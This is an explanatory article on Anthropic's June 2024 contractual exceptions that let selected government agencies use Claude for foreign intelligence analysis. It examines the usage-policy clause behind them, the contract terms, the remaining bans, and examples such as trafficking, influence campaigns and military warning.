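# Anthropic's June 2024 usage-policy exceptions for government agencies

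## What Anthropic announced in June 2024 and the rules it changed

In June 2024 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced that selected government agencies, which it did not name, could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. This work involves interpreting information about foreign powers, organizations or people for a government. Anthropic's public rules did not clearly allow it, so the company drew up exceptions for its contracts with the selected agencies and kept the rules unchanged for everyone else. It said its bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations would still apply to these agencies.

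Anthropic announced the exceptions as part of a product release, in a post of 26 June 2024 titled *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The post began with the news that the models Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community and in AWS GovCloud. AWS is Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. The marketplace, which AWS (2024) dates to 2016, is an online catalog where intelligence agencies find, test, buy and deploy software. GovCloud is a set of data-center regions that AWS isolates from the rest of its cloud for US agencies and other customers with sensitive work.

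GovCloud can hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and AWS lets only US citizens on its staff administer GovCloud. In January 2024 AWS opened the marketplace in its Secret Region, a cloud that is disconnected from outside networks and accredited for classified data up to the Secret level. The catalog there held 170 products from 30 vendors. Anthropic did not say in its post whether Claude was available in that region.

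Claude 3 came in three versions, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Amazon, 2024), and the government release left out Opus, the most capable. AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available* (2024) says Haiku became available in GovCloud's western region on 31 October 2024, four months after Anthropic's post. That date applies to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several AI companies, so the June release may have used a different route.

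Most of the uses that Anthropic suggested to governments in the post needed no exception: better services for citizens, faster document review, data analysis for policymakers, and realistic training scenarios. Intelligence analysis was the difficult case because of the rules that every Claude customer accepts.

### How a usage policy binds a customer

A usage policy is a company's list of what people may and may not do with its product. It binds customers only because the contract they agree to includes it. The policy in force at the time of the announcement was Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024 and replaced its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023). It stayed in force until 15 September 2025, when its successor took effect, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*.

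Under an archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms, an individual who used the service agreed to a contract that included the Acceptable Use Policy. Larger customers may receive the policy as an attachment to a negotiated agreement. Thomson Reuters, the information company, hosts a copy of Anthropic's 2023 policy under the heading "Exhibit F", the sort of label lawyers give such attachments.

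US agencies that buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft, under the federal General Services Administration's purchasing schedules, accept a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* adapted for government. An agency may use Claude only in compliance with the 6 June 2024 policy, which is attached in full. It must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information from Anthropic, including requests to verify how it is using Claude. These terms are later than the announcement (some attachments took effect in May 2025), and an intelligence agency may well have signed different ones.

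Under the same terms, a new version of the Usage Policy generally does not apply to an agency's current order unless the agency buys more services during that order's term, but changes required by law take effect immediately. If the agency considers an update a material change, the two sides negotiate. Any other amendment requires a document signed by both sides, and an exception for a single agency would presumably take that form.

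If a customer breaks the policy, Anthropic may "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access. The 2023 version listed milder responses: a warning, a change to the product's safety settings, or suspension. Anthropic also assigned its Trust and Safety team to detect violations and enforce the rules.

These remedies are less certain against a federal agency than they look. The Anthropic terms for agencies allow immediate suspension or termination for a breach, but only as far as the law permits, and they refer to the Contract Disputes Act, the statute that governs disputes between federal agencies and their contractors. Another clause requires Anthropic to keep providing the service while a dispute is pending and to comply with the decisions of the contracting officer, the official who handles the contract for the government. An agency that denied breaking the rules could therefore argue for keeping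 its access during the dispute.

### The Usage Policy of 6 June 2024

The policy has three parts. The first, the Universal Usage Standards, applies to every user, whether an individual, a developer or a business. It contains twelve groups of prohibitions, on subjects such as child safety, critical infrastructure, fraud and sexually explicit content. The five bans that Anthropic later said still applied to agencies all draw on this part.

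The High-Risk Use Case Requirements permit certain uses, with conditions, in seven areas: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism. When Claude's output amounts to advice for the public or a decision about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified professional must review it first, and the organization must disclose that it uses Anthropic's services. Intelligence is not on the list, so an agency's analysts did not have to get an expert to check Claude's work under this part unless the work also fell into a listed area such as law.

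Under the Disclosure Requirements, operators of customer-facing chatbots and organizations whose products give minors direct access to the model must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system.

The difficulty for an intelligence agency was the section of the universal standards on criminal justice, law enforcement, censorship and surveillance. It prohibited users from targeting or tracking a person's physical location, emotional state or communication without consent, and gave facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples. The policy does not mention intelligence work. Summarizing a foreign ministry's published statements would probably have been fine, but using intercepted messages to work out who runs a covert influence campaign, and from where, looks a lot like tracking people's communications without their consent. An agency lawyer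 could not have been confident that the policy allowed such work.

### What changed from the 2023 policy

Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, a summary for customers, lists three changes: more detail about whom the rules cover, a separate category for high-risk uses, and the new disclosure requirements. It does not mention government customers, but the old and new policies differ in several ways that matter to them.

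| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government customers | No special provision | Anthropic may agree different restrictions with certain governmental customers |
| Tracking people | All users: no targeting or tracking of location, behavior or communication without consent. Businesses: also no gathering of information on a person or group in order to track, target or report on their identity | All users: no targeting or tracking of physical location, emotional state or communication without consent |
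| Battlefield management | Banned for businesses | Banned for all users |
| Weapons | No designing, marketing, helping to distribute or utilizing | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing |
| Censorship for a government | No specific ban | Banned |
| Law enforcement | Banned for businesses, with limited exceptions for US law enforcement bodies | Banned for all users, with limited exceptions for law enforcement bodies in general |

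The new policy was stricter in some places. Besides the ban on identifying content for a government to censor, Anthropic added bans on systems that infer people's emotions and on sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions or religion.

The surveillance rules changed partly in the other direction. The 2023 rule for businesses covered searching for information on an individual or group in order to report on their identity, which describes much intelligence work. The 2024 text drops that wording. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have treated a government agency as a business in 2023, so the practical effect may have been small. Still, the general rule had become slightly more permissive of intelligence analysis before any exception applied.

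In June 2024, Anthropic removed "utilize" from the weapons rule's list of forbidden acts, yet twenty days later it described its policy as restricting "the design or use of weapons". Other rules in the policy, on acts of violence and battlefield management, cover some uses of weapons.

### The three texts behind the exceptions

Anthropic set out the exceptions in three places, and no single one gives the whole picture.

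The tailoring clause came first, in the Usage Policy of 6 June 2024. This single sentence lets Anthropic agree on different use restrictions with certain governmental customers if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. The clause does not mention intelligence or limit which prohibitions a contract can change.

On 26 June, Anthropic announced that it had used that power and "crafted a set of contractual exceptions" that allowed agencies it had carefully selected to carry out legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of possible military activity. The post also listed restrictions that remained and said which models the exceptions covered. Anthropic committed to regularly evaluating its government partnerships and their effects, but did not specify who would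 do the evaluating or whether it would publish the results.

The help-center page, "Exceptions to our Usage Policy", is a short support article that was online by late 2024 and is still listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards* collection. It covers much the same ground as the announcement, with small but important differences in wording. In the announcement, the exceptions already exist and "allow" foreign intelligence analysis, while on the help-center page Anthropic "may allow" it. The June post uses "for example" to introduce the whole set of exceptions as one instance of how Anthropic was adapting its service agreements to governments. The help-center page uses the phrase to introduce foreign intelligence analysis as one instance of what an exception might permit, which leaves room for others.

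The lists of remaining bans also differ. In the announcement, Anthropic named disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. The help-center page lists the same four and adds domestic surveillance.

The omission probably did not mean that Anthropic was permitting domestic surveillance in June. Both texts state that all other restrictions in the Usage Policy remain, then introduce the list with "including", so the named bans are examples, not a complete list. Anthropic's terms for agencies have a clause providing that "including" is not limiting. That clause governs a contract, not a blog post, but it would be strange for the company to use the word differently in public.

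Even so, the addition clarifies the exception's limit. The 2024 Usage Policy contains no separate ban on domestic surveillance. It has one rule against tracking people without their consent, which doesn't distinguish between a country's own residents and foreigners. Permission for foreign intelligence analysis has to loosen that rule to some degree, or it would permit very little. Someone who read only the announcement would have to guess where the loosening stopped. The help-center page sets the limit at domestic surveillance but doesn't define the term.

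The announcement and the help-center page also only describe contracts. An agency's obligations depend on the contract it signed, and Anthropic did not publish any such contract with either text.

### The limit to ASL-2 models

Anthropic restricted the exceptions "at present" to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The term comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy requires stricter safeguards for models at higher levels, a system modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

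An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities but does not yet add much to what a malicious user could do without it. Anthropic's example is a model that can give instructions for building a biological weapon, but only ones that are too unreliable to help or no better than what a search engine would find. A model reaches ASL-3 when it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows a limited ability to act autonomously. When it introduced the levels, Anthropic judged that Claude appeared to be at ASL-2.

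The limit therefore meant that the exceptions did not cover any future model that Anthropic considered dangerous in this sense, until the company decided to extend them. It offered little protection against the misuse that people usually fear from intelligence agencies, because the levels measure how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe. An ASL-2 model can still be very good at reading through thousands of intercepted messages.

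## Anthropic's power to write different terms for a government customer

The June 2024 exceptions are based on the tailoring clause, a sentence in the Usage Policy that lets Anthropic adapt a contract's restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if it judges the protections adequate.

Anthropic would have much of this power without the clause. A company that writes its own rules can agree to different ones with any customer, and the terms under which federal agencies buy Claude already allow any amendment both sides sign. The clause adds public notice that some governments may be working under different rules, and a few conditions Anthropic has set for itself. The wording of those conditions determines how much they limit the company.

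### The wording, phrase by phrase

Anthropic "may enter into contracts", so no agency has a right to different terms. Any different terms have to be in a contract, so a sales manager's assurance over the phone would not count. Under the terms for federal agencies, a blog post wouldn't either, because the contract documents make up the parties' entire understanding about the service. The clause doesn't require different terms to have an expiry date or approval from anyone senior at the company.

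The contracts are for "certain governmental customers". That probably rules out a defense contractor that buys Claude for itself, even if all its work is for an intelligence agency. An agency's own contract could, however, cover contractors who use the agency's account. It is less clear whether state-owned companies, public universities and international organizations such as NATO qualify, because the policy does not define "governmental". "Certain" implies that some governments won't qualify, but the clause contains no criteria for choosing.

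The phrase "public mission and legal authorities" narrows Anthropic's options most. In American usage, an agency's legal authorities are the statutes and orders that empower it to act. A foreign intelligence service may have the authority to study a foreign official's communications, but a tax office generally does not, so a contract that let the tax office do this would be hard to reconcile with the clause. Anthropic could also tailor terms to be stricter, allowing an agency with a narrow mission fewer uses than the public policy does.

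This limit restrains an agency only as much as the law does. A censorship ministry in an authoritarian state also has a public mission and statutes to support it. Even in a democracy, the law may permit more than Anthropic would want. During its 2026 dispute with the Department of War, the US administration's name for the Department of Defense, Anthropic pointed out that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

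The clause leaves it to "Anthropic's judgment" whether the protections are good enough. An outsider could prove that they were inadequate without proving that Anthropic broke the clause, because the test is what the company believes. The clause also applies this judgment at the time Anthropic enters a contract. If the company changed its mind a year later, it would need a right in the contract to end or renegotiate the deal.

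Finally, restrictions and safeguards must together be "adequate to mitigate the potential harms". Anthropic can therefore replace a restriction with a safeguard that serves the same purpose, such as human review of Claude's output or access limited to a small group of approved users. The policy does not define "applicable safeguards", so it is unclear whether an agency's internal oversight counts or only measures that Anthropic controls. It also does not specify how much reduction in harm is "adequate".

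Foreign intelligence analysis is hard to reconcile with this test. The public rule protects people from being tracked without their consent, and an analyst who follows a foreign general through intercepted messages is tracking the general without consent, however good the safeguards are. Anthropic may understand the harm narrowly, as abusive surveillance, or it may accept the harm to the general because early warning of an attack is worth more. The sentence just before the clause supports the second explanation because it describes the whole policy as a balance between beneficial uses and potential harms, although the clause itself mentions only the harms.

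### What the clause leaves out

Nothing in the clause limits it to the United States or to democracies. Anthropic's June announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, uses the phrase "elected governments" in a general remark about how AI could change the way they serve their constituents, but its later passage on the exceptions refers only to "carefully selected government agencies".

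Other documents partly limit who can use Anthropic's services. Its Supported Regions Policy lists the countries where it offers them, and its terms for federal agencies forbid giving access to anyone under US sanctions, but neither requires a government to be elected.

An interior ministry in a supported country might want to use Claude to find insults to the head of state that the law requires it to remove from the internet. The ministry would be a government customer with legal authority for the work, and the work would be part of its public mission. Anthropic's public usage policy bans identifying content for a government to censor, but the clause allows contracts that change such restrictions. The only remaining requirement is the adequacy condition, and Anthropic decides whether the contract meets it.

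Anthropic would almost certainly refuse a government customer's request to allow censorship, since in June 2024 it listed censorship among the uses that remained banned. But that refusal would depend on the company's judgment, and future management could decide differently without changing the policy.

The clause does not list any bans that no contract could lift. Such a list would settle these cases in advance. As written, the ban on developing biological weapons is as open to tailoring as the ban on erotic chats, although no plausible safeguards would be adequate for a biological weapons contract. The bans that Anthropic named in June 2024 belong to one set of exceptions and would not limit later ones. In 2026 Anthropic said mass domestic surveillance was one of two uses that its contracts with the Department of War had never included, but the company took and defended that position in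 a particular dispute, and it does not appear in the clause.

The clause also does not require Anthropic to publish an exception, name the agency or let anyone outside the company review its judgment. Few people would be in a position to object. An agency that has won looser terms has no reason to complain that the safeguards are too weak, and the people its analysts study are not parties to the contract.

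A contract might still become public under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that gives the public access to government records. Anthropic acknowledges this in its terms for federal agencies, but where the law allows, an agency must warn Anthropic before releasing the company's confidential information, so that Anthropic can look for an exemption. The act exempts properly classified records, so an intelligence agency's terms are among the least likely to become public, which helps explain the later dispute over secret exceptions.

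### An exception to rules for "all users and use cases"

The clause has remained in the policy through two revisions. Anthropic made the first partly to address cybersecurity and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and announced it in *Usage policy update* (2025). *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), an entry on the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, records the clause in March 2026, when that version was in force. Anthropic kept the clause word for word in the current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026.

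The sentence is the same, but it now covers more because it applies to whatever restrictions the policy contains. In 2024, for example, the tracking rule covered a person's physical location, emotional state and communication. The current rule adds online activities and associations, among other things, and extends to "analysis of previously collected data", which comes close to describing an intelligence analyst's job. In 2024 an agency's lawyer could have argued that some of this work needed no exception, but the current text makes that much harder to argue.

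The tracking rule belongs to the Universal Usage Standards, which appear to contradict the clause that allows exceptions to them. In the current version, these prohibitions "apply to all users and use cases". In 2024 they applied to "all users including individuals, developers, and businesses", a list that did not mention governments. Anthropic has therefore made the statement more categorical while keeping the exceptions clause. ConductAtlas, for one, has taken the new wording at face value and summarizes the standards as "absolute prohibitions".

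Treating the standards as a default can reconcile the two statements. The standards apply to every user and every use case governed by the public policy, and the clause explains how a government customer can get a contract with different rules. Lawyers usually let a specific provision prevail over a general one, and they try to read a document so that every sentence has some effect. If no contract could change the universal standards, the clause would have little effect.

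The statements conflict if "all" is read literally. An agency with an exception is a user, and intelligence analysis is a use case, so at least one prohibition does not apply to all users and use cases. Confining the clause to the other parts of the policy, such as the requirements for human review and disclosure, would preserve the literal meaning, but it would not fit the June 2024 exceptions, which had to loosen the tracking rule, already one of the universal standards. This reading is more plausible now than in 2024, because the high-risk areas now include decisions about public benefits and asylum, which are government work.

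A court would probably read the standards as a default, and that reading matches Anthropic's conduct. Most people would not understand the sentence that way, though. Anthropic could remove the problem by adding "except where a government contract provides otherwise".

### The terms an ordinary agency accepts

Most agencies probably never negotiate under the tailoring clause. They can buy Claude on standard terms through the Multiple Award Schedule, the General Services Administration's (GSA) catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA, the federal government's central purchasing agency, announced in August 2025 that it was adding Claude. It removed Anthropic on 27 February 2026, after President Trump directed agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA then reversed the removal.

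The Schedule remains open to agencies. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), Anthropic announced a 40% discount for government customers on 27 October 2026, with no minimum spend, and said that about 500 US federal, state and local organizations were using Claude.

The 2025 Schedule terms for sales through Carahsoft apply the public Usage Policy by default, and the attached copy includes the tailoring clause. An agency that wants a different rule has to negotiate it. The government addendum that Anthropic described in its 2026 lawsuit may have come about similarly.

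The delay before a new policy applies to an agency's current order gives the agency a protection that ordinary customers may lack. An older version of the standard commercial terms incorporates a policy that Anthropic may update, and that provision does not exempt existing customers. Because of the delay, two agencies can be under different versions of the public rules at the same time, even if neither has an exception. For instance, an agency partway through an order from August 2025 could have kept the 2024 rules after the new ones took effect for other customers that September.

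Anthropic's right to suspend or terminate an agency's access is subject to federal contract law, and the financial consequences of a breach are small. The Schedule terms require the customer to defend Anthropic if someone sues over a use that violates the policy, but they exempt federal agencies covered by the Anti-Deficiency Act, which stops agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided.

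The terms also cap most damages at twelve months of fees. Anthropic's earlier offer to agencies cost $1 per user, as Wilkinson reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The cap would be almost nothing for an agency paying that price under these terms.

Anthropic may also have trouble finding out about a breach. When an agency uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic's technology does not give the company access to the agency's account or the content in it. Anthropic then relies more on its right to ask the agency how it is using Claude, and what it learns depends on how candidly the agency answers.

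In 2026 GSA considered reversing the default. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a contract clause that GSA proposed on 6 March. The clause would have taken precedence over any other AI-related terms, including a seller's terms of service. An early draft would also have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose".

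Agencies with a contract clause licensing any lawful use would hardly have needed exceptions, because the clause would have applied whether or not Anthropic thought the safeguards adequate. GSA pulled back from that license in its June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA then issued a revised clause as policy, effective 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints. The government may run its own automated tests of the model and stop using it at any time. If an officer has added the clause, the agency's terms depend on GSA's wording as well as Anthropic's.

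### Changing the rules and changing the safeguards

Non-government customers can also ask Anthropic for different treatment. The current policy mentions a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which eligible users can apply to join. Both programs adjust Anthropic's real-time safeguards, the automatic controls that block or limit some of Claude's outputs. These controls can interfere with legitimate work, and Anthropic notes that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation.

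Suppose a bank hires a security tester to break into its systems. The Usage Policy permits the work because the bank has authorized it, but a safeguard might block the tester's requests because they look like an attack. The tester can apply for adjusted safeguards through the cyber program. The rule against breaking into systems without authorization still applies to the tester, as it does to everyone else.

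Looser safeguards would not make it permissible for an intelligence analyst to track someone without consent, so the analyst's agency needs a contract that changes the rule itself. The contract does not automatically change the model's behavior. Claude could still refuse some of the work, and the agency might need adjusted safeguards as well. In the policy, Anthropic invites security and life-sciences users to apply, but it describes no application process for a government that wants different rules.

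Much government security work needs no exception. Anthropic gives the example of a US federal security team that used its Claude Mythos model to find and patch a serious vulnerability in a critical system in about two days. A team that tests its own agency's systems is within the public rules, and could apply to the cyber program if the safeguards blocked its work. The program would not cover a military unit that wanted to break into a foreign government's network. That unit would need a contract under the tailoring clause, but in June 2024 Anthropic kept its ban on malicious cyber operations even for the agencies it had selected.

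## Foreign intelligence analysis, the use that was allowed

Anthropic did not define "foreign intelligence analysis" when it allowed selected agencies to use Claude for it. An American agency's lawyers would probably start with the National Security Act of 1947, the law that created the CIA. The United States Code's *Definitions* (2023) defines foreign intelligence as information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or about international terrorist activities. Congress added the reference to terrorism in October 2001. *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the main order on how US intelligence agencies operate, has almost the same definition.

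Both definitions depend on whom the information is about. An agency can find foreign intelligence in an intercepted call, a newspaper or a conversation in Chicago. The people involved don't have to be dangerous, so a foreign central banker's views on interest rates and a foreign journalist's travel plans count, as do a foreign general's war plans.

The act defines counterintelligence separately, as information and activities that protect against foreign spying, sabotage and assassination. One of Anthropic's examples, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, is partly counterintelligence. The overlap matters little while an agency is only studying the saboteurs, because information about a foreign government's sabotage is also foreign intelligence. But the executive order's definition of counterintelligence includes activities to "deceive, exploit, disrupt" the other side, which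 go beyond analysis.

### Analysis and the work around it

Intelligence agencies describe their work as a cycle. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs lists six steps: planning and direction, collection, processing and exploitation, analysis and production, dissemination, and evaluation. Analysis is the step where someone works out what the material means. The table distinguishes analysis from other things a government might do about a foreign militia preparing to attack an embassy.

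| Activity | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Obtaining information | Tapping the militia commander's phone |
| Analysis | Working out what the information means | Concluding from the calls that an attack is likely within two weeks |
| Covert action | Influencing conditions abroad while hiding the government's role | Secretly paying a rival faction to split the militia |
| Targeting | Choosing people or objects to attack | Picking the militia's weapons depot for an air strike |
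| Law enforcement | Investigating crimes and preparing cases for court | Gathering evidence to charge the militia's fundraiser |

Executive Order 12333 defines electronic surveillance as the acquisition of a nonpublic communication without consent. Under this definition, an analyst who reviews a call that colleagues have already recorded is not conducting surveillance. Anthropic's rule against tracking people's communications was not limited to acquisition, so the analyst could comply with the order and still break the Usage Policy.

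It is not always clear what counts as analysis. Translation belongs to the processing step, but an exception that excluded it would be nearly useless, so Anthropic presumably meant to include it. Advice from analysts to collectors is harder to classify. After reading a month of the militia's calls, an analyst might ask Claude which phone the agency should tap next. Claude would have to analyze the calls to answer, but the agency would use the answer to collect more intelligence. A cautious agency would let Claude point out what is still unknown, such as who supplies the explosives, and leave the choice of phone to its staff.

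The same organization may do several of these jobs. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration are law enforcement agencies with intelligence branches that belong to the US Intelligence Community. The executive order allows intelligence agencies to take part in law enforcement investigations of foreign spying, terrorism and drug trafficking, unless another rule prevents it.

### What "legally authorized" adds

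Anthropic limited the exception to "legally authorized" analysis but did not specify whose law has to authorize it. For a US agency, it is almost certainly US law. It can hardly be the law of the country under study, since most countries prohibit foreigners from spying on them. Executive Order 12333 similarly gives no authority to violate the Constitution or statutes "of the United States" and does not mention other countries' laws.

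Anthropic's help-center page uses the phrase "in accordance with applicable law", which is slightly weaker than "authorized". Analysis can accord with the law simply because no law forbids it, while "authorized" suggests that some law gives the agency the job. The difference probably matters little for an intelligence agency, because the order already authorizes the whole Intelligence Community to "analyze, produce, and disseminate intelligence".

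The government mostly decides for itself what the law authorizes. An intelligence agency may collect, keep or share information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The Attorney General also approves techniques that would require a warrant in a criminal case, if the agency wants to use them inside the United States or against an American abroad. Approval requires probable cause to believe that the technique is directed against a foreign power or its agent. Courts and congressional committees also have roles, but Anthropic has one only if its contract provides for it.

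Presidents can also change some of the rules without a vote in Congress, and they amended Executive Order 12333 in 2003, 2004 and 2008. If an amendment authorized more kinds of analysis, Anthropic's exception could expand with it, even if the company hadn't agreed to the change.

It is also unclear whether the agency must have obtained its material lawfully, because "legally authorized" describes the analysis. Suppose a friendly foreign service hands over messages that it stole in breach of its own country's law. The order forbids US agencies from asking others to do what it prohibits, but an American analyst may still have full authority to read messages that no US agency requested.

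Even lawful analysis can be controversial. The order requires agencies to use the least intrusive feasible techniques inside the United States or against Americans abroad, but it has no equivalent requirement for foreigners abroad. So an agency might be able to have Claude summarize the private messages of a foreign opposition politician, or of an adviser to an allied prime minister. Many people who approve of Anthropic's three examples would object to that.

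### Combating human trafficking

Anthropic has never disclosed which lines of the Usage Policy it waived for the selected agencies. The rules discussed below are therefore inferred from the June 2024 text and from what each task would involve.

A trafficking ring might recruit women with false job offers in one country and move them through a second to a third. As a foreign organization, it is a proper subject of foreign intelligence. An analyst's file might contain intercepted chats in three languages, airline and hotel records, bank transfers and informants' reports. Claude could translate the chats, list every name, alias and phone number, and put the journeys in order. It might point out that two recruiters with different names use the same phone, or that a payment to one hotel comes two days before each journey. The analyst would check these links against the originals, then write an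 assessment of who runs the ring and which route it will use next.

Following the recruiters' movements and chats would breach the policy's tracking rule. The file would also be a problem under the privacy rule, which prohibits collecting or accessing private information without permission, including "non-public contact details" and confidential data. If the analyst worked for a police force, the ban on law enforcement uses would also apply.

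The ordinary policy already had an exception to that last ban. Law enforcement organizations could analyze data to locate missing persons, "including in human trafficking cases", and use Claude for related applications that did not impair anyone's liberty or human rights. Police looking for a missing person therefore needed no special contract. Trafficking is the easiest of Anthropic's examples to defend and the closest to what the public rules already allowed. The June exception mainly helped agencies outside law enforcement, and analysts who wanted to study traffickers before anyone had reported a victim missing.

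If the ring's leader flew to Miami, prosecutors would want the file. The executive order lets intelligence agencies share incidental evidence of crimes and assist the police in ways the law does not forbid, so passing on the finished assessment would probably be allowed. But asking Claude to draft an arrest warrant application would be a law enforcement use, and Anthropic's announcement contains no exception for that.

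### Identifying covert influence and sabotage

A case from before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine illustrates this work. The Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), based on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders, describes how Ukraine's security service tracked secret meetings between Russian intelligence officers and Ukrainian civil servants and politicians. Many took place in luxury hotels in Turkey or Egypt, where the Ukrainians went posing as tourists. Russia hoped these people would help it from inside Ukraine when the time came. Russian recruiters also approached chauffeurs and low-level officials, often while pretending to work for a Ukrainian agency, so some recruits may not have known whom they were helping.

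An analyst with a similar problem could give Claude two years of travel records and ask which officials had stayed in the same hotels as known Russian officers. Most matches would be innocent, because thousands of tourists visit the same resorts. Claude could then look for repeated overlaps, unexplained payments or jobs with access to secrets, and list the ordinary explanations for each match.

If several hundred accounts claimed to belong to local voters before a foreign election, Claude could compare their phrasing, posting times and translation errors for signs of an influence campaign. It could also set out competing explanations, such as a government operation, a commercial marketing firm, or real activists copying each other's slogans.

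Both tasks involve tracking people without consent and probably using their private data. They may also breach the rule against having Claude "assign scores or ratings to individuals" based on their trustworthiness or social behavior. A list of officials ranked by how likely they are to work for Russia is effectively a trustworthiness rating. Analysts would find it hard to sort thousands of travelers without something similar, so Anthropic either waived the scoring rule or expected agencies to do the ranking themselves.

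Anthropic uses the word "identifying" in this example. An agency that has identified a network of fake accounts may also want to infiltrate it with its own fake accounts or feed it false information. That would be counterintelligence or covert action rather than analysis, and Anthropic kept its ban on disinformation campaigns.

### Warning of military activity

Warning intelligence is analysis meant to detect an attack before it happens. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), a textbook by a US analyst who specialized in the field from 1949 to 1980, distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a step an adversary would be expected to take before a war, such as calling up reservists, and an indication is evidence that the adversary is taking it. Analysts keep a list of indicators and check incoming reports against it.

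Strategic warning can come months ahead, while tactical warning comes when forces are about to move or are already moving. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) applies these terms to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. American and British agencies gave strategic warning three months before the invasion. Tactical warning came on 19 February, five days before it, when Russia set up field hospitals near the border.

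An analyst watching a similar buildup could give Claude six months of satellite-image reports, intercepted military messages and local news. Claude would match each item to the indicator list, note which indicators had no evidence, and retrieve older reports that newer ones helped explain.

This would help analysts use facts they already have. Grabo considered overlooking such facts a major cause of failed warnings. Reviews after every great crisis found relevant facts that analysts had not used, partly because the volume of material can grow tenfold just when they have the least time. In 1962, the US analysts who followed the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely separately from those who followed Latin America, and most of the research that might have connected Soviet behavior over Berlin with the missiles in Cuba came after the crisis.

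Faster reading would not have prevented every failure. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence had an informal checklist of what Egypt would need before it attacked: long-range air power and enough Scud missiles. Copple describes how Egypt planned a different kind of attack and held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal until troop surges there looked routine. Shortly before the war, it also announced the release of 20,000 reservists. If Israeli analysts had given Claude the same checklist, it could easily have reached the same wrong answer sooner. Grabo also found that a minority of analysts had often made the best judgments in a crisis, so a tool that combines many reports into one summary could obscure the minority view.

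Reading officers' intercepted messages would breach the tracking rule, though counting tanks in satellite photographs doesn't track any particular person. The ban on battlefield management applies less clearly, because before a war there is no battlefield. But a regularly updated map of a foreign army's units looks much like a battlefield management display, and it becomes one if fighting starts. Anthropic may have waived the tracking rule for warning work and kept the ban on battlefield management, or loosened both.

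### Does early warning open a window for diplomacy?

Anthropic justified this example by saying that advance warning would open "a window for diplomacy to prevent or deter" military activity. Governments do use warnings this way. In April 2021, US intelligence suggested that President Putin might use a speech to make the case for military action in Ukraine. President Biden called Putin, urged de-escalation and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and a day later the Russian army announced that its exercises at the border were over.

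The success did not last, and Russia began a larger buildup in the autumn. Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to threaten severe economic and political consequences. Burns reached Putin only by phone, and Putin ignored the warning and stuck to prepared talking points. Russia invaded three and a half months later. The Taipei Times account concludes that Putin had already chosen war by the June summit, although the CIA never established exactly when he decided. If so, diplomacy and deterrence had little chance of preventing the invasion, however early the warning came.

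The warning did have other diplomatic value. Gurantz (2024), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that military restraint, diplomacy and the release of intelligence together placed responsibility for the war firmly on Russia, which helped win allied and public support for Ukraine.

A correct warning can also come with a wrong forecast that distorts the response. American officials expected Russia to win quickly. When Ukraine's defense minister asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November 2021, it firmly refused. He later compared Ukraine to a neighbor with three days to live, whom people pity but don't give expensive medicine.

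Leaders may respond to a warning with force as well as diplomacy. Grabo says the purpose of warning is to let them "take military and political actions to counter the threatened attack". A government that expects an attack may decide to strike first, and the US government justified its February 2026 attack on Iran this way. According to the Arms Control Association, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration knew that Israel would attack, expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, and struck first to reduce casualties. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that Iran was planning preemptive strikes of its own.

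The intelligence behind this was disputed. *US intel did not suggest a preemptive strike from Iran* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2026) cites three people familiar with private briefings, where administration officials told congressional staff that the intelligence did not show Iran preparing to strike first. Even so, a prediction about Iranian military activity had become an argument for war. ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told a House committee that only the president could determine whether Iran posed an "imminent threat". On that view, analysts can estimate what another country will do but do not decide what their estimate justifies.

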